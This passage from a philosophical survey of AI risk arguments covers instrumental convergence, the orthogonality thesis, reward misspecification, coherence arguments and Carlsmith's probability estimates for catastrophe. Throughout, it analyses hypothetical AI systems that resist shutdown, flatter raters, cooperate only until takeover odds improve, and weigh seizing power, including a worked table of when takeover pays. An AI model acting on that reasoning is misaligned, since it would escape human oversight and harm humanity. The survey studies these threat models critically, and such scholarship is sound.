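The first customer should rule out a town and the second should name a favourite. We can't tell which offer a customer will prefer unless we know something about what customers tend to like. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. The proof doesn't affect the pairs in his first table, but most real choices probably aren't among them.

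The problem largely disappears if one option gives the agent absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A customer who could choose her town would do at least as well as she would under either offer, whatever her preferences. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power, and much less if they have many rivals, so that seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Even absolute power isn't always worth a sacrifice. The customer who dislikes only one town can already avoid it by ruling it out, so she would pay nothing extra to choose her town.

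### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On this view, Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that this claim seems obvious only if "promotes" is left undefined.

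Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need a baseline to compare the action against. Doing nothing fails as the baseline in Sharadin's example of a job applicant who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin also rejects two other baselines.

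Whether acquiring extreme resources promotes most goals depends on the alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those two. Sharadin notes that people could prevent that by guaranteeing AI systems a basic income. It would be more worrying if most agents had reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources, but doing so doesn't promote many goals. For example, if Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar.

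Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that having a fortune is different from pursuing one, since the pursuit is difficult and may fail disastrously. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more. Some defenders of Bostrom's view answer that pursuing power would have smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

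Sharadin also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world a better fit for it. If the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, each grain counted improves the fit, but owning a power station doesn't. On its own, this account seems to leave out most instrumental goals. Buying a train ticket doesn't make the world any more like one in which you have heard your daughter's concert, but it is an obvious step towards hearing it. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, combine fit with probability, which would count buying the ticket as promoting the goal. But their account is also comparative, so whether an action promotes a goal again depends on what the agent would do instead.

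This affects Bostrom's argument, which combines convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If a superintelligent agent could want almost anything, we can't assume that it wants something open-ended. The argument must then also work for easy goals like buying gum and modest ones like being middle class. Sharadin thinks it fails for both.

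His objection is stronger against the claim about unlimited resources than against the claim about resisting shutdown. An agent that knows about its off switch would have to choose, roughly, between blocking it and leaving it alone. The earlier numerical example compared these two actions, and its reasoning applies to a limited task as well as an open-ended one. A third option, such as finishing the task before anyone reached the switch, could still change the agent's choice.

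### Whether goals are random draws

Gallow and Tarsney both consider agents with random goals, and Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that we know nothing about what the agent wants. But developers choose the data a model learns from and the behaviour they reward. Similarly, we predict a child's first language by finding out what the parents speak, not by giving every possible language the same weight. Nobody could describe most of the goals Gallow samples from, let alone train a system to have them.

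None of the three claims that developers pick goals at random. Gallow calls the worry about training fair but sets it aside. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have goals that are close to random. He uses the random draw to represent ignorance, and we are quite ignorant of what training produces. A system may learn the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. If developers can't tell which goal their system has learned, it makes sense to consider a range of possible goals.

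Some possibilities may deserve more weight than others. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that an agent will accept correction, and has no idea what its goals would be if it didn't. If three-quarters of the possible goals in that case favour avoiding shutdown, as they did for the robot at the junction, the chance that the agent has such a goal is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. That is far below 75%, though still alarming if the agent is very powerful. Most of the difference comes from the developer's confidence, which the theorems can't justify.

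Even when training gives a system the wrong goals, those goals probably won't be random. A system trained to win customers' approval might want approval itself, but it is very unlikely to want something unrelated to its training, such as reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron. Goals related to training aren't necessarily safer, though. Companies want agents that can finish long projects without help, and training for that could favour goals that are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Training could also give an agent a strong dislike of taking power. Tarsney argues that, if we have no evidence either way, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion to it, but developers who train against power-seeking have some reason to expect the aversion.

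Some of Tarsney's results don't depend on goals being random. The result in the second row of his first table holds for every agent that maximises expected value and isn't indifferent to everything, however it got its goals. But it may not apply in practice to an agent that objects to seizing power, because for that agent, an outcome reached by seizing power is different from the same outcome reached honestly. The more powerful situation would then no longer offer everything the less powerful one did.

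### Where the three disagree

Gallow, Tarsney and Sharadin agree that instrumental convergence alone doesn't make catastrophe the default, but they disagree about how much of the thesis is true. Sharadin thinks we can say very little until we know an agent's goals and its alternatives. Gallow finds real biases but doesn't think they amount to seeking power. Tarsney thinks agents do tend to prefer power when one situation clearly offers more of it, and that this could matter a great deal if near-absolute power is attainable.

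Gallow is closer to Tarsney on the second premise of the combined argument than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change its desires, which is the kind of interference the premise is about.

Gallow and Tarsney also differ on how likely power-seeking must be to matter. Gallow is testing Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and stresses that an action can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. They could agree on every probability and still seem to disagree, because a risk can be too high to accept even when it is much too low to make catastrophe the default.

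## Whether an advanced AI would pursue a narrow goal at all

The second premise of the combined argument concerns a system with a narrow goal, one that leaves out most of what people care about. The paperclip maximiser has such a goal and also pursues it without limit. No company wants to build a system like that, so anyone who worries about one has to show first that it is possible and then how it could arise.

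### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom pictures them as the axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A satnav that finds the fastest way to a hospital will find the fastest way to a casino equally well. Bostrom thinks a search for good plans can serve any goal in the same way, so an agent can get better at searching without changing its goal.

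He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose urgent goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent could have goals that seem irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, including scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays, and planning is what would make an AI system powerful.

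The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that almost all combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible from the much stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Similarly, a carmaker can paint a car almost any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of the weaker claim, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist, both as real machines and as mathematical ideals that would need too much computing power ever to run.

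*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similarly modest conclusion about trained systems: excellent means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system cares about human welfare or dislikes power. This is enough to answer someone who expects a superintelligent system to be good simply because it is intelligent, but it gives no reason to expect a narrow goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. It describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but a tiger has values too, and it still kills deer. If intelligence and values develop together, we should expect an AI system's values to reflect how it learned, and those values could be good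 or bad for us.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument for catastrophe. They state that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

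They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. They say each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow from the two together.

Müller and Cannon don't think that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would repair the argument either. If it means general intelligence, the second line becomes doubtful, because people can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A system far beyond us in nearly every field should be able to do that too. The first line becomes doubtful if intelligence is purely instrumental. A chess program that knows nothing beyond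 the board is no threat, and to become dangerous it would have to start thinking about its power supply and its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a vastly improved Go program would be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

An advanced AI that could question its narrow goal wouldn't have to abandon it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but will find it harder to believe because it is false. Similarly, a Go program can consider whether something is more important than winning. It will agree that something is more important to people, but carry on playing because nothing is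 more important by its own goal. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the same point about ethics in general. A superintelligent system might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in doing what they recommend.

Häggström argues that a paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would usually keep its goal, because it could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips.

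People sometimes revise their deepest goals, and it would be odd if greater intelligence removed that ability. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we never revise. Hunger strikers, who refuse food for a cause, are a problem for this suggestion. Dung's more convincing answer is that training may fix an AI system's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, which might not be true of people. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

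Häggström's defence comes close to making the thesis true by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, he replied that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". That may be right, but it leaves open which of the two goals a real system would have. Müller and Cannon's objection is more persuasive as a claim about likelihood. A system that learns from human writing might pick up our habit of questioning goals, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't make this unlikely.

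### Whether knowing what is right would be enough

Häggström takes seriously one way in which Müller and Cannon could still be right. It requires three things to be true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it but gives it some probability. If true, it would reduce the risk without removing it.

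Philosophers disagree about the first and third conditions, which they call moral realism and moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% internalism. Between about 7% and 41% could therefore hold both views. The share would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but it is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

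In any case, Dung argues that internalism offers less protection than it seems to. Internalists hold, roughly, that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. They can accept that an ethics professor might say all the right things and be completely unmoved, but they deny that the professor is making sincere moral judgements. If a superintelligent system said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

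A system that acted on objective morality might not favour us either. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's book in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximised. A superintelligent system might then rearrange all available matter to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as it could. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so the system would replace us.

Dung discusses a more modest suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to ethical considerations and learning to respond to facts may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, highly intelligent systems would probably, though not necessarily, have decent goals. That would weaken the argument for danger without refuting the orthogonality thesis. Dung replies that a system could have moral ability without moral motivation, but his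 reply misses part of Railton's suggestion if responding to ethical considerations includes being motivated by them. Researchers would have to find out by experiment whether the two kinds of learning are connected in AI systems.

### Whether it would understand what people meant

In older stories about AI risk, a machine often causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally, as happened with King Midas's wish. Thorstad quotes an example from Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

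A system intelligent enough to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research would surely know that nobody wanted it to. Thorstad tested this point on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, about two years before his paper came out. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, its answer was no, because the goal was to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad concludes that we can't assume superintelligent systems would understand morality or instructions so poorly that their designers would have to spell out every goal in full.

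GPT-4o's age doesn't weaken his argument, since later models would presumably answer at least as well. The exchange makes it hard to believe that a machine would destroy us through a misunderstanding. But it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do, because developers reward models for answers like this one, and a system with terrible goals would give the same answer to stay in use. GPT-4o also had no way to infect anyone. A better test would be to give a model tools and a task and observe what it does.

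Still, a language model's answers are some evidence of how it will act, because the same network produces its plans when it works as an agent. If its reasoning about a task normally includes the fact that people would object, that could affect what it does next. We would treat a ready and correct answer from a person as some sign of decency, though we might also want evidence of how they had behaved in the past.

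### What training rewards

A system can fully understand what its developers want and still learn to do something else, because training rewards what developers measure, which may differ from what they want. Thorstad illustrates this problem, called reward misspecification, with an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. The agent stopped watering and put a bucket over its head, which earned the reward by hiding the tomatoes from view.

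His example of goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct, is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also learned to seek the keys for their own sake, and where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced AI, because the agents were very simple. A language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, and any current one can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He also expects wider training to leave less room for goals to go wrong in new situations, as wider experience does in people. Some misalignment would remain, but misalignment can be as minor as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

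His point about wider training is strong, but the one about explanation is weaker, because the reward may favour behaviour that the model itself could criticise. Suppose raters score a model's answers to 100 questions, and a flattering falsehood scores higher than the honest answer in two of them. The model may be able to identify the honest answer in all 100 cases, but training will still push it towards flattery where flattery scores higher. Understanding might even make this worse, since a model that understands its raters well can predict when flattery will fool them.

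Dung goes further and argues that in reinforcement learning the reward seems to determine the system's final goal. Developers can train the same kind of system to excel at earning almost any reward, including silly ones like a video game score, so he sees something like the orthogonality thesis at work in current research. The key-hoarding agent is a problem for the claim that the reward determines the goal, because it was never rewarded for hoarding keys. Turner also rejects the idea that a system's goal is simply its reward, but Dung's case for orthogonality doesn't depend on that idea. If goals come from the reward together with accidents of training, they still don't come from the system's understanding of ethics.

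He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. Perhaps only rich and varied training can do this, and perhaps such training tends to produce rich and varied goals. A system rewarded for helping doctors, lawyers and plumbers would have little chance to develop a fixation on paperclips. It could end up wanting approval, completed tasks, or something English has no word for. Those goals would be broader than making paperclips, but they could still be narrow in the sense that matters for the second premise, because they could leave out most of what people care about.

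### Whether it would behave as a maximiser

An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on a single scale. Much of the theory of instrumental convergence describes agents of this kind, and the usual reason for expecting advanced AI to resemble them is the coherence argument. Bales and colleagues report its simple form:

1. Others can exploit an agent that doesn't behave as an expected utility maximiser.
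2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't let others exploit them.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers, and will have goals in that sense.

Omohundro illustrates this exploitation with a driver who has circular preferences among three cities. Anyone who charged him £10 for each move he wanted to make could take £30 from him and leave him where he started.

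Adam Bales and Thornley both reject the first line of argument, arguing that the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is much less direct than it suggests. The driver could keep his odd preferences and refuse to pay for a third move because he remembers the first two. Thornley's proposal for safe agents relies on a similar ability to make a plan and stick to it. An AI system also only has to avoid the traps it will actually meet, since it loses nothing by being open to a series of trades that no one ever offers it.

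Another objection is that we can infer very little from the conclusion even if it is true. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, we can assign a value of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it did, and 0 to all the others. The robot then maximises utility perfectly, but it has no plans and will not resist anyone who unplugs it.

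Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, raised a related problem the following year. If an agent's preferences concern only the state it is in, sensible behaviour can look incoherent, such as a delivery driver's trip from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York and back to Memphis. If preferences can concern whole histories, the delivery driver is coherent, but so are the twitching robot and Omohundro's driver, who might simply like driving in circles. To distinguish the delivery driver from the other two, we need to know what kinds of things each agent cares about, and the coherence argument doesn't establish that.

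These objections show that coherence isn't good evidence that advanced AI will have goals, though it may still have them. Coherence also wouldn't make a goal narrow or unlimited. A maximiser can value human welfare and respect for property, dislike resisting shutdown, and value each additional amount of anything else less.

### Services instead of agents

Drexler thinks developers can get the benefits of superintelligence without building an agent that pursues its own goals. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources and then deliver the result. One might design a bridge, another check the design for weaknesses and a third estimate the price, while people decide whether to build it. Other services would develop new ones as new tasks arose. Together, the services could do anything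 a superintelligent agent could do, though none would need a plan for the world beyond its own task.

This is a serious alternative, and parts of the software industry already look like it. It weakens the second premise most if training rewards each service only for the result of its own task, because the bridge-designing service then has nothing to gain from still being switched on next week.

Commercial demand is the main reason to doubt that developers will stop there. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that systems with goals are very useful for complicated work in the real world. If a job takes 200 steps and a person needs five minutes to approve each one, supervising it takes nearly 17 hours. A company that could hand the whole job to an agent overnight would save two working days. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher and Andon Labs' AI shopkeepers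 are attempts to hand over work like this. Customers can also turn services into an agent by running them in a loop. Auto-GPT, an early example that Bales and colleagues mention, did this with a language model by giving it internet access and other tools.

Carlsmith also suggests that goals might emerge without anyone intending them, because training rewards what works, and pursuing a goal is an effective way to complete a difficult task. A service with a big enough task might therefore contain something like an agent.

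We should probably expect agents, but people who pay for long projects rarely want projects without limits. A builder may persist through two years of strikes and bad weather to finish a hospital without wanting to build hospitals across the rest of the county. Demand for autonomous work is good evidence that companies will build systems that pursue goals over months, but poor evidence that those goals will be narrow or have no limit. Sharadin would add that extreme resources do little for a modest goal. The danger is that training for persistence may also teach a system to treat its supervisors as one more obstacle.

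### What most goals favour and what most plans contain

Some writers on AI risk believe they can avoid these questions about goals because the danger lies in the plans. They argue that most plans that would succeed at a hard enough task, such as inventing a way to run a human brain on a computer, involve seizing resources or removing people who might interfere. A system that found a successful plan would then probably find a dangerous one, however it worked internally.

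Turner distinguishes this claim, which he calls success-conditioned convergence, from instrumental convergence. The first is that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, and the second is that most goals favour similar actions, such as gaining power. He argues that both depend on assumptions about how the AI makes decisions, because the world determines which options exist and what each would require, but something about the AI determines which one it picks. He imagines himself in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The building makes it impossible to have both, but it isn't the reason he chooses the apples.

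Suppose 1,000 plans would have a good chance of achieving some scientific goal, and 990 of them involve taking over other people's computers. The best of those 990 has a 95% chance of success, and the best of the other ten has a 90% chance.

| How the AI picks its plan | Chance that it picks a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| At random from the 1,000 | 99% |
| The highest chance of success | 100% |
| The highest chance of success among plans that take nothing from anyone | 0% |

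All three systems face the same plans. The third gives up five percentage points of success to avoid harm, a sacrifice that Turner calls the alignment tax. It is up to the AI whether to accept this tax, whose size depends on the world. If a task had no safe plans, the danger would lie in the task itself, and the only safe choice would be not to attempt it.

Turner is right that the number of dangerous plans can't settle the matter by itself, but a critic has replied that it may still be a good guide. When someone shuts the door between two equal containers of gas, one side will almost never hold more than 55% of the particles, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A very fast device could in principle sort the particles by opening and closing the door for each one, but the mere possibility of such a device doesn't undermine this explanation. Likewise, an AI that reliably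 chose safe plans might be possible, but so unlikely that we could ignore it.

Developers do quite a lot to filter out dangerous plans, and the comparison works only if they do nothing. A language model first learns from human writing, in which most plans for curing a disease don't involve seizing power, and its later training penalises many kinds of harm. Nobody knows whether this filtering would still work for plans unlike any that people have thought of, which are the plans one would want a superintelligent system for. Turner accepts that a weaker claim may be true, namely that a system trained very hard for success alone might by default become the kind that picks dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

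### Two opposed predictions

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training for success on hard tasks rewards persistence and the ability to get around obstacles, and they argue that a system with enough of both behaves as though it wants things. They expect those wants to be only loosely related to the training. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy, though people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

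Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies even to an AI with a mix of strange preferences rather than a single narrow goal, as long as a world without people could satisfy those preferences better. The comparison with evolution illustrates well how a process can produce goals that differ from what it selected for. But developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, question a model about what it wants and retrain it if the answers are worrying, although the answers may not be reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than this evidence allows that the preferences remaining after such correction would be fatal.

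The computer scientist Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks developers can choose their systems' goals. In a 2019 public debate about instrumental convergence with Russell and others, he argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, credits LeCun with some good points but finds the debate confused. He says the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system would learn to seek it.

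In August 2025, LeCun wrote that developers should build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. These would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simpler guardrails, such as not running people over.

LeCun and Yudkowsky both believe that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goals with it, but they disagree about whether developers can choose the goals. If LeCun's design worked, it would remove much of the uncertainty about what training produces, but someone would still have to specify empathy precisely enough that a very capable system couldn't meet the specification without being empathetic. Most companies are instead training language models, whose goals nobody can yet write in directly.

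## From seeking some power to disempowering humanity

The combined argument shows only that the companies may be building a system that resists human control. A system that blocked its off switch for an afternoon to finish a task would fit that description, but people would still be in charge of the world. An argument for catastrophe needs to show that systems would go much further.

The argument needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. Goal Pursuit is the weaker claim that many agents would pursue those things, and it doesn't specify how far they would go. Nearly everyone pursues some money, for example, but hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because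 people expect to fail, but also because most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example of the same gap in an AI system. The system runs an electricity grid and should supply two towns, but in some storms it sends power only to town A. This behavior is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power in the political sense. It would be seeking that kind of power if it broke into other computers to work out how to keep town A supplied, or if it resisted people's attempts to take it off the grid. Even then, people would have lost control of only one grid. The system would fit Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if it sought enough control to protect town A's supply from everyone permanently.

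Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents would try to do. A full argument for catastrophe also has to address whether they would succeed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report sets out such an argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would do for them. The argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

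| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
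| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but didn't give new figures for the separate premises.

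The fifth premise moves the argument from serious harm to the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, falls far short of that. People might respond to the first disasters by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to big cuts in the use of nuclear power in some countries. But people would have less time to respond if AI systems were improving very quickly, and a more careful developer might fall behind a less careful one.

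Because the total is the product of the six figures, doubling any one doubles the total. If the third premise were 80% likely instead of 40%, the total would be 10.3%, and if it were 10% likely, the total would be 1.3%. The first two premises look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, given the leading companies' plans and what their systems can already do. Someone who considered both certain would get nearly 10% from the other four, without changing their view of how AI systems behave. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood.

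Multiplying many steps can also make the result too low. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky, who calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and describes three ways it can happen:

- People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose someone should be 99% sure of each of ten premises but never goes above 90%. The product comes out at 35% when it should be 90%.
- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings, that would suggest people were bad at controlling them, and the fifth premise would look more likely than it does today.
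- The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

For the last reason, Carlsmith regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. He also tried a version of the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he says, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Using few premises can also make it harder to see how many things have to go wrong.

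Carlsmith also thinks his estimate may be too high, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and the people he discusses AI with most mostly worry about it already. So his report is more useful for finding where people disagree than for its final number. Thorstad disagrees mainly with the third and fourth premises. If he persuaded someone to lower the probability of the fourth from 65% to 6.5%, the final number would fall to about 0.5%.

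### How misaligned a system would have to be

Thorstad's example of minor misalignment is a system that slightly overvalues people's drinking green tea. Nobody would expect a system to take over the world for that reason, but he describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to lead to a takeover.

One is catastrophic underweighting, in which an agent counts some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. Suppose a well-designed agent would count disempowerment as a loss of a million points, and taking control would gain the agent 1,000 points on its other goals. An agent that counted the loss as 100,000 points would greatly undervalue human control but still not take over, while one that counted it as only 100 points would gain overall by taking control.

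The other is rapid swamping, in which an agent values another goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss from disempowering humanity. The agent may count that loss as the full million points. But if each paperclip is worth one point and controlling the world's factories would produce a billion more paperclips, the agent still gains far more than it loses.

A very small mistake can cause rapid swamping. Suppose the agent that overvalues green tea adds only a thousandth of a point for every extra cup, with no upper limit. Getting people to drink another trillion cups would then be worth a billion points. The agent would need to keep people alive to drink the tea, but it could do that without leaving them in charge. The green tea example is reassuring only if the value of extra cups levels off, or if there is no way to get people to drink that many.

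Thorstad argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree of misalignment that the argument for catastrophe needs. This is a fair point about examples such as agents that hoard keys in a simple game. But an agent could give little or no weight to human control without having learned anything strange, if its training never gave it a reason to care who was in charge. As with attitudes to shutdown, this seems less likely for a language model than for an agent trained only to win a game.

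Defenders of the argument can also reply, as they can about the bank robbery, that an agent indifferent to human control would take control for even a small gain if doing so required little effort and was likely to succeed.

### What an agent would weigh

In 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith examined when that would be true. He thought writers on AI risk, including himself, had often been too vague about it.

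He compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. In one of his examples, an employee thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with hacking into her company's payment system and stealing $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live abroad under a false name, and on how much she minds lying and stealing. It also depends on what would happen if the police caught her and on how happy she is in her job.

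The same comparison works for an AI system. Suppose that, for some agent, controlling the world would be worth 100, while a failed attempt would be worth −50 because people would switch it off and undo its work. If *p* is its chance of success and *c* is how strongly it objects to taking over, an attempt is worth

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − *c*

The agent will make the attempt if this is more than it expects from cooperating with people.

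| Agent | Chance of success | Objection to taking over | Value of an attempt | Value of cooperating | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as capable as a person | 1% | 0 | −48.5 | 70 | Cooperate |
| More capable, but with strong rivals | 60% | 0 | 40 | 70 | Cooperate |
| Superintelligent | 99% | 0 | 98.5 | 70 | Take over |
| Superintelligent, with an objection | 99% | 40 | 58.5 | 70 | Cooperate |
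| Superintelligent, with a better offer | 99% | 0 | 98.5 | 99 | Cooperate |

The agents in the first three rows have the same goal and care equally little about people. They act differently because their chances of success differ, and the turning point is 80%. Superintelligence matters so much to the argument because the same goal can favour cooperation at one level of ability and takeover at a higher one, without the agent becoming greedier. Carlsmith's 2021 report makes a similar point about people. Most don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort isn't worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

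The agent in the second row is worrying for a different reason. Like Bostrom's system that calculates decimals of pi, it cooperates only while doing so serves its goals, and it may have a reason to wait until its chances improve.

According to Carlsmith, much of the older literature assumes an AI system that can take over the world very easily and in many ways. For such a system, the consequences of failure hardly matter, so even a slight advantage in taking over could be decisive. In the last row of the table, lowering the value of cooperation from 99 to 98 would change the result.

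Having many routes to power would also help a system that objected to some of them. An agent that refused to lie or kill might still gain control by supplying goods and services that people came to depend on. But an agent that objected to people losing control by any means would object to every route.

Carlsmith thinks it is worryingly plausible that a single superintelligent system could have this much of an advantage, especially if AI improves very fast. He thinks people should try to prevent this and may well succeed. He expects it to be harder to avoid a broader vulnerability, in which people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seize power or because efforts to restrain them keep working.

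Developers can therefore work on an agent's goals, its abilities, or both. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime, which people do partly by teaching children that stealing is wrong and partly by making stealing difficult. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people would mostly address abilities. They could keep the chance of a successful takeover low even if training had given a system bad goals.

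Limiting how far ahead an agent looks would also help. An agent with ten minutes to finish a programming task may not have time to break into other computers and use them. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the unlimited future, though some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, require planning that far ahead.

### What cooperation could offer

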